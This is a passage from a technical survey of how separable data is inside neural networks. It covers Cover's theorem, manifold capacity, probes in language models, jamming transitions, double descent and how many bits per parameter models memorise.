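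Gerace and colleagues tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles. In the main experiments, they passed the digits and photographs through a large random matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function, and the clothing through a *scattering transform*, a fixed set of wavelet filters whose output hardly changes when an image shifts or rotates. They did not use raw pixels, some of which are zero in every image, which means the data may not span all their nominal dimensions. For both the square loss and the hinge loss, the measured values on all three datasets fell on the theoretical curve for pure noise.

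This agreement is closer than the theorems guarantee, since different kinds of real images are unlikely to form clouds of identical shape. Gerace and colleagues constructed a mixture of two clouds with very different shapes and found only small deviations from the curve. They also report that the clouds in the real data had fairly similar shapes after the feature maps were applied. However, all of these feature maps were fixed in advance and the labels were always random, so the experiments do not test how separable the *true* labels are.

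The effective dimension of real data depends on how wide a separation one requires. Data with 1,000 coordinates might vary strongly in 50 directions and have only a tiny amount of noise in the other 950. If any separation counts, however narrow, the noise directions are as useful as the others, and the threshold for random labels is 2,000 points. But a hyperplane that relies on the noise directions needs very large weights and separates the classes by a very narrow margin. With a penalty on large weights, the loss does depend on how the data vary in each direction, as Gerace and colleagues confirmed on the same images, and directions with little variation count for less.

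### Similar inputs that must share a label

In most tasks, similar inputs tend to have the same label. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a small shift or rotation, and *Statistical learning theory of structured data* starts from this observation. In *Beyond the storage capacity*, Rotondo, Pastore and Gherardi (2020) studied a minimal version of this structure. The inputs are N pairs of unit vectors, and every pair has the same overlap ρ, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The pairs otherwise point in random directions. A labeling is *allowed* only if it gives both vectors in each pair the same label, so there are 2ᴺ allowed labelings. The load is now the number of pairs per dimension.

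Cover's count is enough to solve the case of perpendicular pairs (ρ = 0). The 2N points have C(2N, d) realisable labelings, including those that split some pairs. Reflecting one member of a pair through the origin gives an equally likely arrangement, so on average the realisable labelings are spread evenly over all 2ᴺ patterns of agreeing and disagreeing pairs. Only one of these patterns has every pair agreeing, so the average number of realisable allowed labelings is C(2N, d)/2ᴺ. In three dimensions, this average is 2 for one pair and rises to 4 for three pairs, then falls to 2.1 for six pairs and below 1 for eight.

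Cover's count never falls as points are added, but the count for pairs can, because each new pair has two effects. It creates new labelings because it can take either label, but it also eliminates every old labeling whose hyperplanes all pass between its two members. The first effect weakens as the load grows, because fewer labelings allow a new point to take either label. The second continues at a steady rate, so eliminations eventually outnumber additions.

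For pairs with any overlap, the count follows an approximate version of Cover's rule:

C(N + 1, d) = ψ C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1) + (1 − ψ) C(N, d − 2),

where ψ is the probability that a random hyperplane has both members of a pair on the same side. If the members coincide, ψ is 1 and Cover's rule returns. Solving the rule for large d gives two thresholds, both in pairs per dimension.

| Overlap ρ | ψ | Half of the allowed labelings are realisable | Typically none is realisable beyond |
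|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 1.6 | 29 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | no limit |

The first threshold is the ordinary capacity, at which a *randomly chosen* allowed labeling stops being realisable. The second, which Rotondo and colleagues discovered, concerns whether *any* allowed labeling is realisable. The two thresholds are far apart. For 500 pairs with an overlap of 0.5 in 100 dimensions, a load of 5, the rule gives roughly 10³⁹ realisable labelings out of some 10¹⁵⁰ allowed ones, so a labeling picked at random is almost certainly not realisable.

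Both transitions are sharp, but the second is sharper. Relative to the load, the window around the ordinary capacity narrows as 1/√d, while the window around the second transition narrows as 1/d. Rotondo and colleagues also sampled random pairs in three dimensions and recorded whether at least one allowed labeling was realisable. The results were consistent with the predicted boundary even at that small size.

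A similar transition occurs for single points with random labels if the classifier has to keep a margin. Keeping the boundary a given distance from a point is the same as giving one label to the whole ball of that radius around it, so the ball replaces the pair. Rotondo and colleagues estimated the load beyond which no labeling can be realised with the required margin. That load grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero, which agrees with Cover's result that some labelings are realisable at any load.

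The result may also help explain why classifiers do better on new data than theory guarantees. Standard guarantees become stronger when fewer labelings are realisable, but they usually rely on upper limits on that number, which keep growing as points are added. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* argues that these limits are far too loose for structured data, where the number of realisable labelings eventually falls. So far this is a proof of concept, because the calculation covers only pairs, small groups and balls, while real images of one object form large continuous families. For those families, researchers use a quantity called manifold capacity.

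The calculation of the second transition assumes that the pairs lie in random directions, with no regard to any boundary, so real data can still be separable at a high load. If there is a gap between cats and dogs and no pair straddles it, one allowed labeling remains realisable however many pairs are added. Randomly placed pairs would almost certainly not be separable beyond the second threshold, so if a data set is, its points must be arranged around a boundary.

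Suppose a hyperplane in a layer with 1,000 units separates 50,000 pictures of cats and dogs, a load of 50. This is consistent with Cover's theorem and doesn't require an exceptional classifier. If one direction in the layer reliably distinguishes the two animals, a million pictures would be just as separable. If the experimenter shuffles the labels, separation becomes practically impossible near two pictures per effective dimension, far below a load of 50. Two is therefore a baseline for random labels, and only measuring the layer can show how far beyond it the true labels stay separable.

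## Measuring separability inside trained networks

Every new photograph of a cat adds a point to a layer, so the number of points per dimension depends on how many photographs someone collected. To describe the layer itself, researchers count classes instead of points. The representations of all possible inputs from one class make up its *class manifold*. Mathematicians reserve "manifold" for smooth curves and surfaces, but Chung and Abbott explained in *Neural population geometry* (2021) that in practice a class manifold is usually a cloud of points, because experimenters sample only some of the possible inputs and the responses can be noisy.

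### Counting classes instead of points

If a layer with d units has P class manifolds, there are 2ᴾ ways to label the classes plus or minus, with every point in a class sharing the same label. The *manifold capacity* is the largest number of classes per dimension, P/d, at which most of these labelings are linearly separable. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, extended Gardner's method to calculate it for manifolds of any shape, assuming that the manifolds lie in random directions and that P and d are both large.

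The capacity is above zero even if every manifold contains infinitely many points, and it lies between two extremes. If each manifold shrinks to a single point, the capacity is Cover's 2. If each manifold instead extends without limit in D directions, a separating hyperplane must be parallel to all of those directions, or it would cut through the manifold. Each class therefore removes D of the d dimensions available to the weights. Cover's count applies to the class centres in the remaining d − PD dimensions, so the threshold is P = 2(d − PD), or P/d = 2/(1 + 2D). For D = 16, that is about 0.06 classes per dimension.

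Between these extremes, a manifold acts like a point that the hyperplane must clear by a margin. Suppose each class is a D-dimensional ball whose radius is a fraction R of its centre's distance from the origin. In the units of Gardner's margin formula, the centre is √d from the origin, so the radius is R√d. The ball extends in only D of the d dimensions, and the unit vector perpendicular to a typical hyperplane has a component of length about √(D/d) within those D dimensions. The nearest point of the ball is therefore closer to the hyperplane than the centre is by R√d × √(D/d) = R√D. As long as the centre clears the hyperplane by that much, the whole ball is on the correct side.

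Chung and colleagues refine this slightly by dividing R√D by √(1 + R²), because points away from the centre are a little further from the origin. They use the result as the margin m in Gardner's formula. The approximation works well when D is about 5 or more. For R = 0.25 and D = 16, R√D is 1, the corrected margin is 0.97, and the capacity is about 0.54. A layer with 1,000 units could separate most labelings of about 540 such classes, compared with 2,000 single points.

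| Radius R | Dimension D | Capacity (classes per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (points) | – | 2 |
| 0.125 | 16 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.54 |
| 0.125 | 64 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.11 |
| unlimited | 16 | 0.06 |

The third and fourth rows illustrate a trade-off that Chung and Abbott point out. A class that varies a little in many directions can be about as hard to separate as one that varies more in a few, so we cannot infer the shape of the classes from capacity alone.

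Real classes are not balls, so Chung and colleagues define an effective radius and dimension for other shapes using *anchor points*. A manifold's anchor point is the one point in its convex hull that could replace the whole manifold without changing the best hyperplane. Its position depends on how the other classes lie. The effective radius is the typical distance of the anchor points from the centre, and the effective dimension reflects how many directions they spread over. A small ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long has an effective dimension of about 14. As the whole ellipsoid grows, the short axes begin to matter and the effective dimension rises towards 200. Chung and colleagues' simulated capacities agreed well with the theory over the full range of sizes.

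Manifold capacity is measured on a harder task than most networks face. The coin tosses label about half of the classes plus, whereas a network that names one of 1,000 objects only has to separate each class from the other 999. For single points, capacity grows roughly as 1/(f |ln f|) when a small fraction f of the labels are plus. Chung and colleagues found that capacity for manifolds grows in the same way only if fR² is much smaller than 1. If the manifolds are so large that fR² is well above 1, capacity stays near 1/D even when plus labels are rare.

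### Finding the critical dimension

A trained network has a fixed number of units and a fixed set of training classes, so an experimenter can't keep adding classes until separation fails. Reducing the number of dimensions has the same effect as adding classes.

Researchers usually need to reduce a layer's dimension before testing separability, because separability in the full layer may be uninformative. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used 5,000 images, 50 from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. In a layer with 4,096 units, the load would be 1.2 points per unit, so a hyperplane could separate almost any labeling of the images, even if the layer sorted the classes badly.

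The experimenter therefore projects the activations onto a smaller number of random dimensions, randomly labels each class plus or minus, and uses a solver to check whether a hyperplane separates the two labels. Repeating this with new random labels gives the fraction of labelings that are separable. The experimenter tries fewer dimensions if this fraction is above half and more dimensions if it is below half, until reaching the *critical dimension*, d_crit, where half of the labelings are separable. The capacity is P/d_crit. Stephenson and colleagues used this kind of search to check the theoretical capacity on their own data, and the two values agreed.

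Measured capacities can be compared with two reference cases. If the classes were arbitrary groups of images, the 5,000 points would behave like points with independent labels, so d_crit would be 2,500 and the capacity would be 100/2,500 = 0.04. In general, this capacity is 2/M for M points per class. The perpendicular pairs in the previous section, with a capacity of 1, are the case M = 2. If every class collapsed to a point, d_crit would be 50 and the capacity would be 2. Because the lower value, 2/M, depends on M, capacities from experiments with different numbers of images per class are not directly comparable.

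With finite data, the fraction of separable labelings rises smoothly as dimensions are added. Even in the ideal case where 100 classes have collapsed to 100 points, the fraction rises from 10% at about 44 dimensions to 90% at about 56. The critical dimension, where the fraction is one half, is still well defined because any smooth curve from 0 to 1 crosses one half. Finding it therefore doesn't show that the rise is sharp.

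As with single points, testing the sharpness of the threshold would take measurements at several sizes, which here means different numbers of classes with about the same geometry. This is difficult with real data because adding classes to a data set usually adds some that resemble those already there. Stephenson and colleagues used 100 classes throughout, so their measurements locate the midpoint of a curve but don't test its sharpness.

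### How separability changes from layer to layer

Uri Cohen, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky applied the theory to networks trained to recognise images in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020). According to Chung and Abbott's review, the 2020 paper showed that information about categories emerges over successive layers through changes in the manifolds' geometry. A single layer of similar units tended to improve one geometric property but worsen another, while the combinations of layers common in such networks improved several at once. Later researchers found a similar progression in networks for speech and language.

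Stephenson and colleagues tested whether this progression depends on the labels being meaningful. They gave some of the training images random labels and trained several image networks until they had fitted nearly all the labels, correct and random. They compared the layers of VGG-16, a widely used network, at two points in training. When the network was most accurate on new images, capacity for the true classes rose with depth. It rose even for the mislabeled training images when the analysis grouped them by their true class, but it stayed near the floor of 0.04 when the analysis grouped them by their random labels.

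At the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed, but the last layers had regrouped the mislabelled images. Capacity for the random labels had risen well above Cover's baseline, and capacity for the true classes of the same images had dropped. The baseline therefore applies only to layers that were not trained on the random labels. Training can make even meaningless groups separable, so high capacity on the training images does not prove that a network has learned anything general.

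The theory's assumption that classes lie in random directions is false for real networks, in which dogs and wolves, for example, have similar representations. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, calculated the effect of such correlations. If the classes are balls whose centres have correlation ψ with one another, they behave as if each centre's distance from the origin were multiplied by √(1 − ψ). With ψ = 0.75 the distance halves, so balls with R = 0.25 act like balls with R = 0.5. In 16 dimensions this cuts the capacity from 0.54 to 0.24.

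Correlations between the directions in which the classes vary have the opposite effect. If changing the camera angle moves dogs and wolves along the same direction in the layer, it doesn't move either class closer to a hyperplane parallel to that direction. The classes then behave as if their radii were smaller.

Cohen and colleagues corrected for similar centres by removing the main directions that the centres share. Wakhloo and colleagues compared this correction with their own on a ResNet-50, an image network, trained without labels. The older method substantially overestimated capacity in the later layers, while the new one matched direct simulation. Some published increases in capacity towards the end of a network may therefore be too large. A direct search for d_crit avoids the problem because it assumes nothing about how the classes are arranged, but it is too slow for large data sets.

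#### Trained and untrained networks

In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well each actual class separates from all the others, whereas capacity concerns typical groupings of classes. Among the hyperplanes that have the whole target class on one side, they look for the one with the fewest points from other classes on that side. The score is 1 minus the ratio of those points to the number of points in the target class, so a score of 1 means exact separation. The measure is *directional* because swapping the target class and the other points can change the score.

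Wei and colleagues applied it to a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and used all 100,000 training images from 200 classes. Before training, their search found exact separation for between 101 and 111 classes in ten of the twelve blocks, and for fewer in the first two. After 20 passes through the data it found 177 in every block, and after 200 passes it was still 177. (These counts are for activations just after each block's nonlinear function.)

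The trained network separated clearly more classes, but the network with random weights already separated about half of them from everything else. Exact separability on training data is therefore weak evidence of learning unless an untrained network fails the same test. The counts are also lower bounds because the search can miss a hyperplane that exists, and part of the gain from training could be that separating hyperplanes became easier to find. It is unclear why the count stops at 177. One possible cause is an image filed under two classes, since even one would make both inseparable.

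Wei and colleagues also proved that a linear layer cannot change their score if it loses no dimensions, because every hyperplane before the layer has a counterpart after it. They checked this by mapping 72,000 hyperplanes across the network's linear layers. Out of 7.2 billion decisions about which side of a hyperplane an image was on, 84 changed, which is consistent with rounding error.

The critical dimension, by contrast, can change at a linear layer. If the layer stretches the direction that distinguishes two classes, random projections pick up more of that direction, so fewer are needed to separate the classes. Exact separability depends only on whether a separating hyperplane exists, while the critical dimension also depends on how large the difference between the classes is relative to the other variation in the layer.

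#### Does high dimension suffice?

In *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, Zhang (2026) argues that high dimension can itself make classes separable. The theorem concerns two classes with different means, whose coordinates vary independently and whose total variance stays bounded as dimensions are added. Zhang concludes that, with enough dimensions, a random member of one class will score higher than a random member of the other when projected onto almost any direction along which the means differ, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof relies on the variance along a random direction shrinking as the dimension grows.

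However, the gap between the means along a random direction shrinks at the same rate as the standard deviation, so the theorem fails as stated. One counterexample is a pair of bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at 1 and −1 on a single axis, with any number of constant coordinates added. All the assumptions hold, yet every projection that distinguishes the means puts a random pair in the wrong order about 8% of the time. For the conclusion to follow, the classes must also become narrower, relative to the gap, along the line that joins their means. Adding dimensions does not guarantee this, and Zhang reports no experiments on whether it happens in trained networks.

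#### Separable classes and wrong answers

A network can also have well-separated classes and still answer badly, because its readout may not use a hyperplane that separates them. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had language models sort sentences into joy, sadness, fear, anger and surprise. Some prompts contained an instruction, and others worked examples. Compared with the bare sentence, an instruction raised the capacity of the representation at the last token (the last word or word fragment of the prompt) from about the eighth layer onwards, and examples raised it further.

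With five examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on the examples chosen. Capacity in the final layer hardly differed between the best and worst runs. Even the worst runs had higher capacity than runs with the instruction prompt, which were more accurate. The classes were separable, and Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the readout was poorly aligned with them. A task score can therefore change a lot with little change in separability.

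### Separability that comes and goes during reasoning

All the measurements so far compare layers. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, followed separability over time as a model worked through a problem in writing. The main task was to evaluate nested logical expressions, like ((True and False) or (True xor True)) but longer, with 31 operations each. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, got 99% of the answers right when it wrote out its steps and 59% when it had to answer immediately.

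The model used a fixed format, so Chun and colleagues could record activations at matching points in its solutions to 256 expressions. They grouped the activations by whether a particular operation came out true or false. With two classes, the capacity is 2/d_crit. If the activations were unrelated to the result, d_crit would be about 128, half the number of points, and the capacity would be about 0.016.

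For each operation, capacity rose steeply just before the model wrote the result and then fell almost to the random baseline. It rose again, though less, when a later operation needed that result. The first rise began in the middle layers, around layers 13 to 15, and then spread to the other layers. After the model wrote the result, the middle layers lost the separation quickly, while the early layers kept it longer.

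Chun and colleagues tested whether the second rise occurred only because the model was about to write the earlier value again. They had the model write a row of asterisks where it would normally have repeated the values, and capacity still rose. They saw similar pulses in two other models on the logic problems, although one of these got only 78% of the final answers right. The pulses also appeared when Ministral read a short description of an applicant and determined whether the person met a set of criteria.

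A linear probe trained to read an operation's result stayed more than 90% accurate while the model computed the next two operations, even though capacity was close to the baseline by then. These findings could both hold if, for example, the result shifts the activations slightly along one direction in which little else varies. A probe can put nearly all its weight on that direction and read the result reliably. A random projection mixes that direction with others that vary much more and mask the shift, so d_crit ends up near its value for random labels.

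Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as information that the model retains and high capacity as information that is ready for use. The experiments establish that the two measures diverge, but they don't settle this interpretation, because the model's later layers are also trained and could pick out a faint direction just as a probe does. The model's attention to an earlier operation, a measure of how much it draws on that part of the text, correlated with that operation's capacity at the time (r = 0.72). This gives the interpretation some support, but it doesn't establish whether high capacity causes the attention or the reverse. The pulses also don't show a sharp threshold, since there are only two classes and each measurement describes one model at one size.

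### Probes that succeed for free

Researchers usually look for a property inside a language model by training a linear probe and checking its accuracy, which is simpler than measuring capacity. But with up to roughly two training examples per dimension, a probe can almost always fit the training data perfectly, whatever the labels mean.

Probes often work in this range. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *RAPTOR* that the number of labelled examples is often similar to the width of the layer or smaller. They trained probes at every layer of six language models on six data sets, including ones for sarcasm and hate speech, and report that the labelled activations were often nearly separable. When data are fully separable, ordinary logistic regression has no finite best weights, as the previous section explained. Gao and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large weights and choose its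 strength by accuracy on held-out examples.

The choice of penalty matters because many hyperplanes may fit the same data. Tuning the penalty instead of fixing it raised test accuracy in each model's best layer by an average of 3.1 percentage points and made the probe's direction more stable. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the examples and retrained the probe, the typical cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. Test accuracy still varied widely between concepts. In the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it was 93% for sarcasm and 77% for hate speech.

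Gao and colleagues also varied the number of training examples and found that test accuracy closely followed a theoretical prediction based on the number of examples per dimension. The median rank correlation was 0.86 over 12 combinations of model, data set and layer. However, the layer's width was constant within each combination, so the number of examples and the number per dimension rose together, and the test can't separate their effects.

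#### Checks on a probe

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Its accuracy on the training data then shows how much of the original fit was due to the dimension alone. Its accuracy on the test data should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the setup probably has a fault, such as copies of the same sentence in both sets.

Shuffling does not detect a probe that memorises a label for each word. Suppose a probe has to tell nouns from verbs, and most of the test words also occur in the training set. The probe could score well by memorising, even if the layer encodes only which word it is. John Hewitt and Percy Liang's *control tasks* (2019) give each word a random label that stays the same throughout the training and test data, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the control task, memorisation could account for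 most of its success. If it scores 55% on the control task, where chance is 50%, memorisation explains very little. Chun and colleagues cite this work, among other studies, as evidence that linear probes can reach high accuracy on random control tasks.

Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. This shows how much of the accuracy comes from the inputs and the architecture. That share can be large, as it is for the vision transformer with random weights.

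A 2025 comparison found that probes for emotion do better in models wider than about 2,000 dimensions, but the wider models also differed in family, total size and training data, so width may not explain the difference. Cover's theorem gives no reason to expect a change at that width, because its threshold also depends on the number of examples and concerns fitting the training data rather than classifying new inputs correctly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, probes were not always more accurate in the wider model. Averaged over layers and data sets, their accuracy was 83.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and 82.5% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which has 5,120.

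## When a whole network can no longer fit its training data

Unlike a linear probe on a frozen layer, a network that trains all its layers can move the points as well as the boundary. Its load is therefore N/W, the number of points per adjustable parameter.

### Counting labelings with more than one layer

A linear classifier can realise the same number of labelings for any N points in general position, but with as few as two hidden units, the number depends on where the points lie. In *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks* (1993), Kowalczyk studied networks whose first layer consists of threshold units, which output 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other. He showed that the number stays constant while the points move, as long as they remain in general position, and calculated it for one kind of arrangement, which random points have with positive probability.

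In his arrangement, the points lie along the curve (t, t², …, tⁿ), where n is the number of inputs. The first point's label and the places where the label switches along the curve together determine a labeling. A hyperplane crosses the curve at most n times, because the crossings are roots of a polynomial of degree n. The h units of the first layer therefore cut the curve in at most nh places, and later layers cannot tell apart two points with no cut between them. Labelings with more than nh switches are out of reach, and Kowalczyk proved that all the others are realisable. N points have N − 1 gaps where a switch can occur, so the count is

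2 Σ binom(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to nh.

For a single unit, Cover's formula gives the number of realisable labelings. One line can realise 92 of the 1,024 labelings of ten points on a parabola, while two lines combined by an output unit can realise 512, exactly half. In general, a network with n inputs and h hidden units can realise half of the labelings when the number of points is N = 2(nh + 1), which is never more than two points per parameter.

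Separation capacity has to hold for almost all arrangements, so this one arrangement limits it to two points per parameter. The VC dimension needs only one favourable arrangement, and in large networks of this kind it exceeds that limit by a factor of about log₂ h. For a linear classifier, the VC dimension is only half the separation capacity.

### Fewer parameters with more digits

Another line of theory concerns how few parameters are enough to fit *any* labels on N points. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) review these results in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that N/d hidden threshold units, or roughly N weights, are enough for points in d dimensions. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that at least (N − 1)/2 parameters are necessary if the points can lie anywhere. But if the points are at least some minimum distance apart, about √N parameters are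 enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Kajitsuka and Sato proved this for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, when the model has to give one label per input sequence. The number of parameters needed hardly depends on the length of the sequences.

Memorizing the data with so few parameters requires many digits in each parameter. If each parameter has b bits, W parameters can describe at most 2^(bW) different networks, and each network produces one labeling of the N points. Realising even half of the 2ᴺ labelings therefore requires bW to be at least N − 1. If W is only √N, each parameter needs about √N bits. With 16-bit parameters, the ceiling is 16 binary labels per parameter. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, proved that transformers with fixed precision need on the order of N parameters for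 some data sets of N items, whether or not they write out intermediate steps. These theorems concern which networks exist, and training may not find them.

### Data points as constraints

When grains are packed densely enough, they cannot avoid pressing on one another, and the loose collection becomes a solid. Physicists call this *jamming*. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, argued that a network becomes unable to fit its training data in much the same way. The parameters correspond to the positions of the grains, and each data point is a constraint, like the requirement that two grains not overlap.

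The analogy is closest for a squared version of the hinge loss, in which each point that falls short of the margin adds half the square of its shortfall to the loss. The same formula gives the energy of grains that repel each other only while they overlap. Let U be the number of *unsatisfied* points, meaning those with a shortfall. The loss is zero exactly when U is zero.

Suppose a network is slightly too small for its data, so training ends at a minimum where the loss is tiny but positive. Every shortfall must then be close to zero. Setting U shortfalls to zero gives U equations in W unknowns, which generally have a solution only if U is at most W.

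At a minimum of the loss, no small change to the parameters reduces it, and this sets a lower limit on U. The curvature of the loss is the sum of two parts. The first comes from how steeply each shortfall changes with the parameters, and it bends the loss upwards in at most U independent directions. The second comes from the curvature of the network's own output, and it bends the loss downwards in some fraction C₀ of the W directions. If U were smaller than C₀W, the first part could not offset the second in every direction, so the loss would still curve downwards in some direction and training would continue. U must therefore be at least C₀W.

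Together, the two limits imply that U/W jumps discontinuously from 0 in a network that fits all its training data to between C₀ and 1 in one that barely fails. Because U cannot exceed N, U/W cannot reach C₀ once W is greater than N/C₀, so a network that large has no minimum where training can get stuck.

Geiger and colleagues argue that C₀ is one half for random data and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. ReLU units also put kinks in the loss, where training can stop even though the loss curves downward. Allowing for the kinks they observed lowers the limit on U/W to about one quarter, so the network size at the transition, W*, should be at most 4N. The argument is not a proof, since it assumes that the constraints are independent, that C₀ does not vanish in large networks and that nearly all the parameters affect the output. Geiger and colleagues checked the last assumption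 and found that only one parameter per hidden unit was redundant.

### Finding the transition

To locate W*, Geiger and colleagues drew random points on a sphere, gave them random labels and trained a fully connected network large enough to fit them all. They then narrowed the layers, keeping the depth fixed, until the network could no longer fit every point in the allotted training time. W* grew in proportion to N, and for a given N it hardly depended on the number of layers or the input dimension. Extra depth therefore did not help these networks fit random data, although deep networks can provably express some functions with far fewer parameters than shallow ones.

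They looked for the jump in networks with about 8,000 parameters and two, three or five hidden layers, trained for ten million steps with the hinge loss. U/W fell to zero below 2.8 points per parameter and settled at about 0.75 above 2.9. Between those values, it was still changing when training ended. Networks of this size could therefore fit more than 22,000 random labels. With three hidden layers, each layer has about 50 units, and a linear readout trained on a frozen layer of that width could fit only about 100.

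The number of unsatisfied points jumps at the transition, but accuracy does not. Just past the transition, most unsatisfied points are still on the correct side of the boundary but fall short of the margin. The number of misclassified points rises smoothly from zero, very slowly at first.

Geiger and colleagues also trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, after reducing each image to the ten combinations of pixels that vary most. In a network with 3,900 parameters, U/W again jumped, and here it reached about 0.5. Fitting the images took far fewer parameters than fitting random data, and W* grew more slowly than N. W* might even level off, as one would expect if a finite network could learn a rule that fits all the digits. Depth again made little difference.

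Each of these jumps comes from networks of essentially one size, so the experiments do not show the transition narrowing as networks grow. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019) expect the variation between runs to vanish in large networks, as it does for grains. The threshold also depends somewhat on the training method.

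The transition is harder to see with cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. Cross-entropy is positive for every point, however confidently the network classifies it, so the total loss never reaches zero. Once the network fits all its data, the weights keep growing, much as they do in logistic regression on separable data. Researchers therefore have to stop training at an arbitrary time, which blurs the transition. The measured W* was still similar for the two losses.

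### The peak in test error

The point at which a model can only just fit its training data is also called the *interpolation threshold*. Spigler and colleagues measured how well networks of different sizes classified new MNIST digits. As W increased, test error first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at W*, and then kept falling slowly as the networks grew. This pattern is called *double descent*. The peaks for three amounts of training data lined up when Spigler and colleagues divided each network's size by the corresponding W*.

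At the threshold, few settings of the parameters fit the data, and with those settings the output must bend sharply to pass through every point, including mislabelled ones. Larger networks can fit the same data in many ways, and Lafon and Thomas explain in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2021) that training tends to favour the smoother fits. For example, in linear regression with more weights than data points, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights.

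When Spigler and colleagues took the lowest test error each network reached during training, as if they had stopped training at that point, the peak at W* disappeared. Much smaller and much larger networks gained little from stopping early. Averaging the outputs of several networks also helps. Spigler and colleagues say they later found that such averages performed best near the threshold, where single networks do worst.

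These remedies change the training procedure, and the threshold depends on that procedure as well as on W. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined *effective model complexity* as the largest number of examples on which a given procedure reaches nearly zero training error. According to Lafon and Thomas, they hypothesized that changes that raise this number reduce test error when the number is well below or well above N, but may increase test error when it is close to N. Longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights raise effective model complexity, so the test error of a fixed-size network can rise to a peak and then fall as training continues. Lafon and Thomas illustrate this with image networks trained on CIFAR-10 after 15% of the labels had been made wrong.

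Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured this complexity directly in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* They trained each network on ever larger samples until it no longer fitted every example, and checked that training had reached a true minimum. On ten classes of synthetic photographs with random labels, the networks fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters, though the number they fitted still grew roughly in proportion to W. With the correct labels, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, fitted more examples than they had parameters, but fully connected networks did not. Training on small random batches let networks fit more examples than training on all the data at once, although many researchers expected small batches to restrain fitting. The number of examples a network can fit per parameter therefore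 depends on the kind of network, the data and the training method.

### How much language models memorise

Researchers measure a language model's capacity in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a trained model's predictions shorten a sequence's encoding to 100 bits, the model must have stored the other 604, because a random sequence contains no pattern to learn.

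As the data set grew, the models stored nearly all of it until they reached a plateau at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision did not increase how much the models could store.

Measurements from 2026 show how much the figure depends on the setup. Tan, Du and Feng (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026) applied the same method to LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. Song and Ye (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026) used short sequences with random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026) searched for the smallest transformer that could recall an entire list of random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object.

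| Source | What was trained | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Whole models, random sequences | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Whole model, random sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | LoRA adapters on a small model, random sequences | 2.0–3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Whole models, at least 1,560 random facts, all correct | 2.0–2.2 |
| Song and Ye | Whole models, random labels | 0.8 |

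*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models without inspecting their internals, summarises two earlier estimates of that capacity as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Song and Ye's value is well below that range. Capacity also depends on where the parameters are. Tan and colleagues found that adapters of nearly equal size stored 3.06 bits per parameter in a model's feed-forward layers but only 2.03 in its attention layers.

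Basareh and colleagues report that capacity grows exponentially with a transformer's width, which seems to conflict with networks storing a fixed number of bits per parameter. A width of about 19 was enough for 49,920 facts. However, the model had a trainable vector for each of 16,640 entities, and these vectors made up 99% of its parameters. When Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, the required width rose from 6 to 45. The two models stored about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter when all parameters are counted, so the total number of parameters predicts capacity much better than the width does.

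#### A step or gradual saturation?

The total number of stored bits levels off at capacity rather than collapsing, so the share of the data that a model stores declines gradually as the dataset grows. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, an adapter on the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98% of the bits in 800 random sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200. Far beyond capacity, training sometimes failed and the adapter stored nothing measurable.

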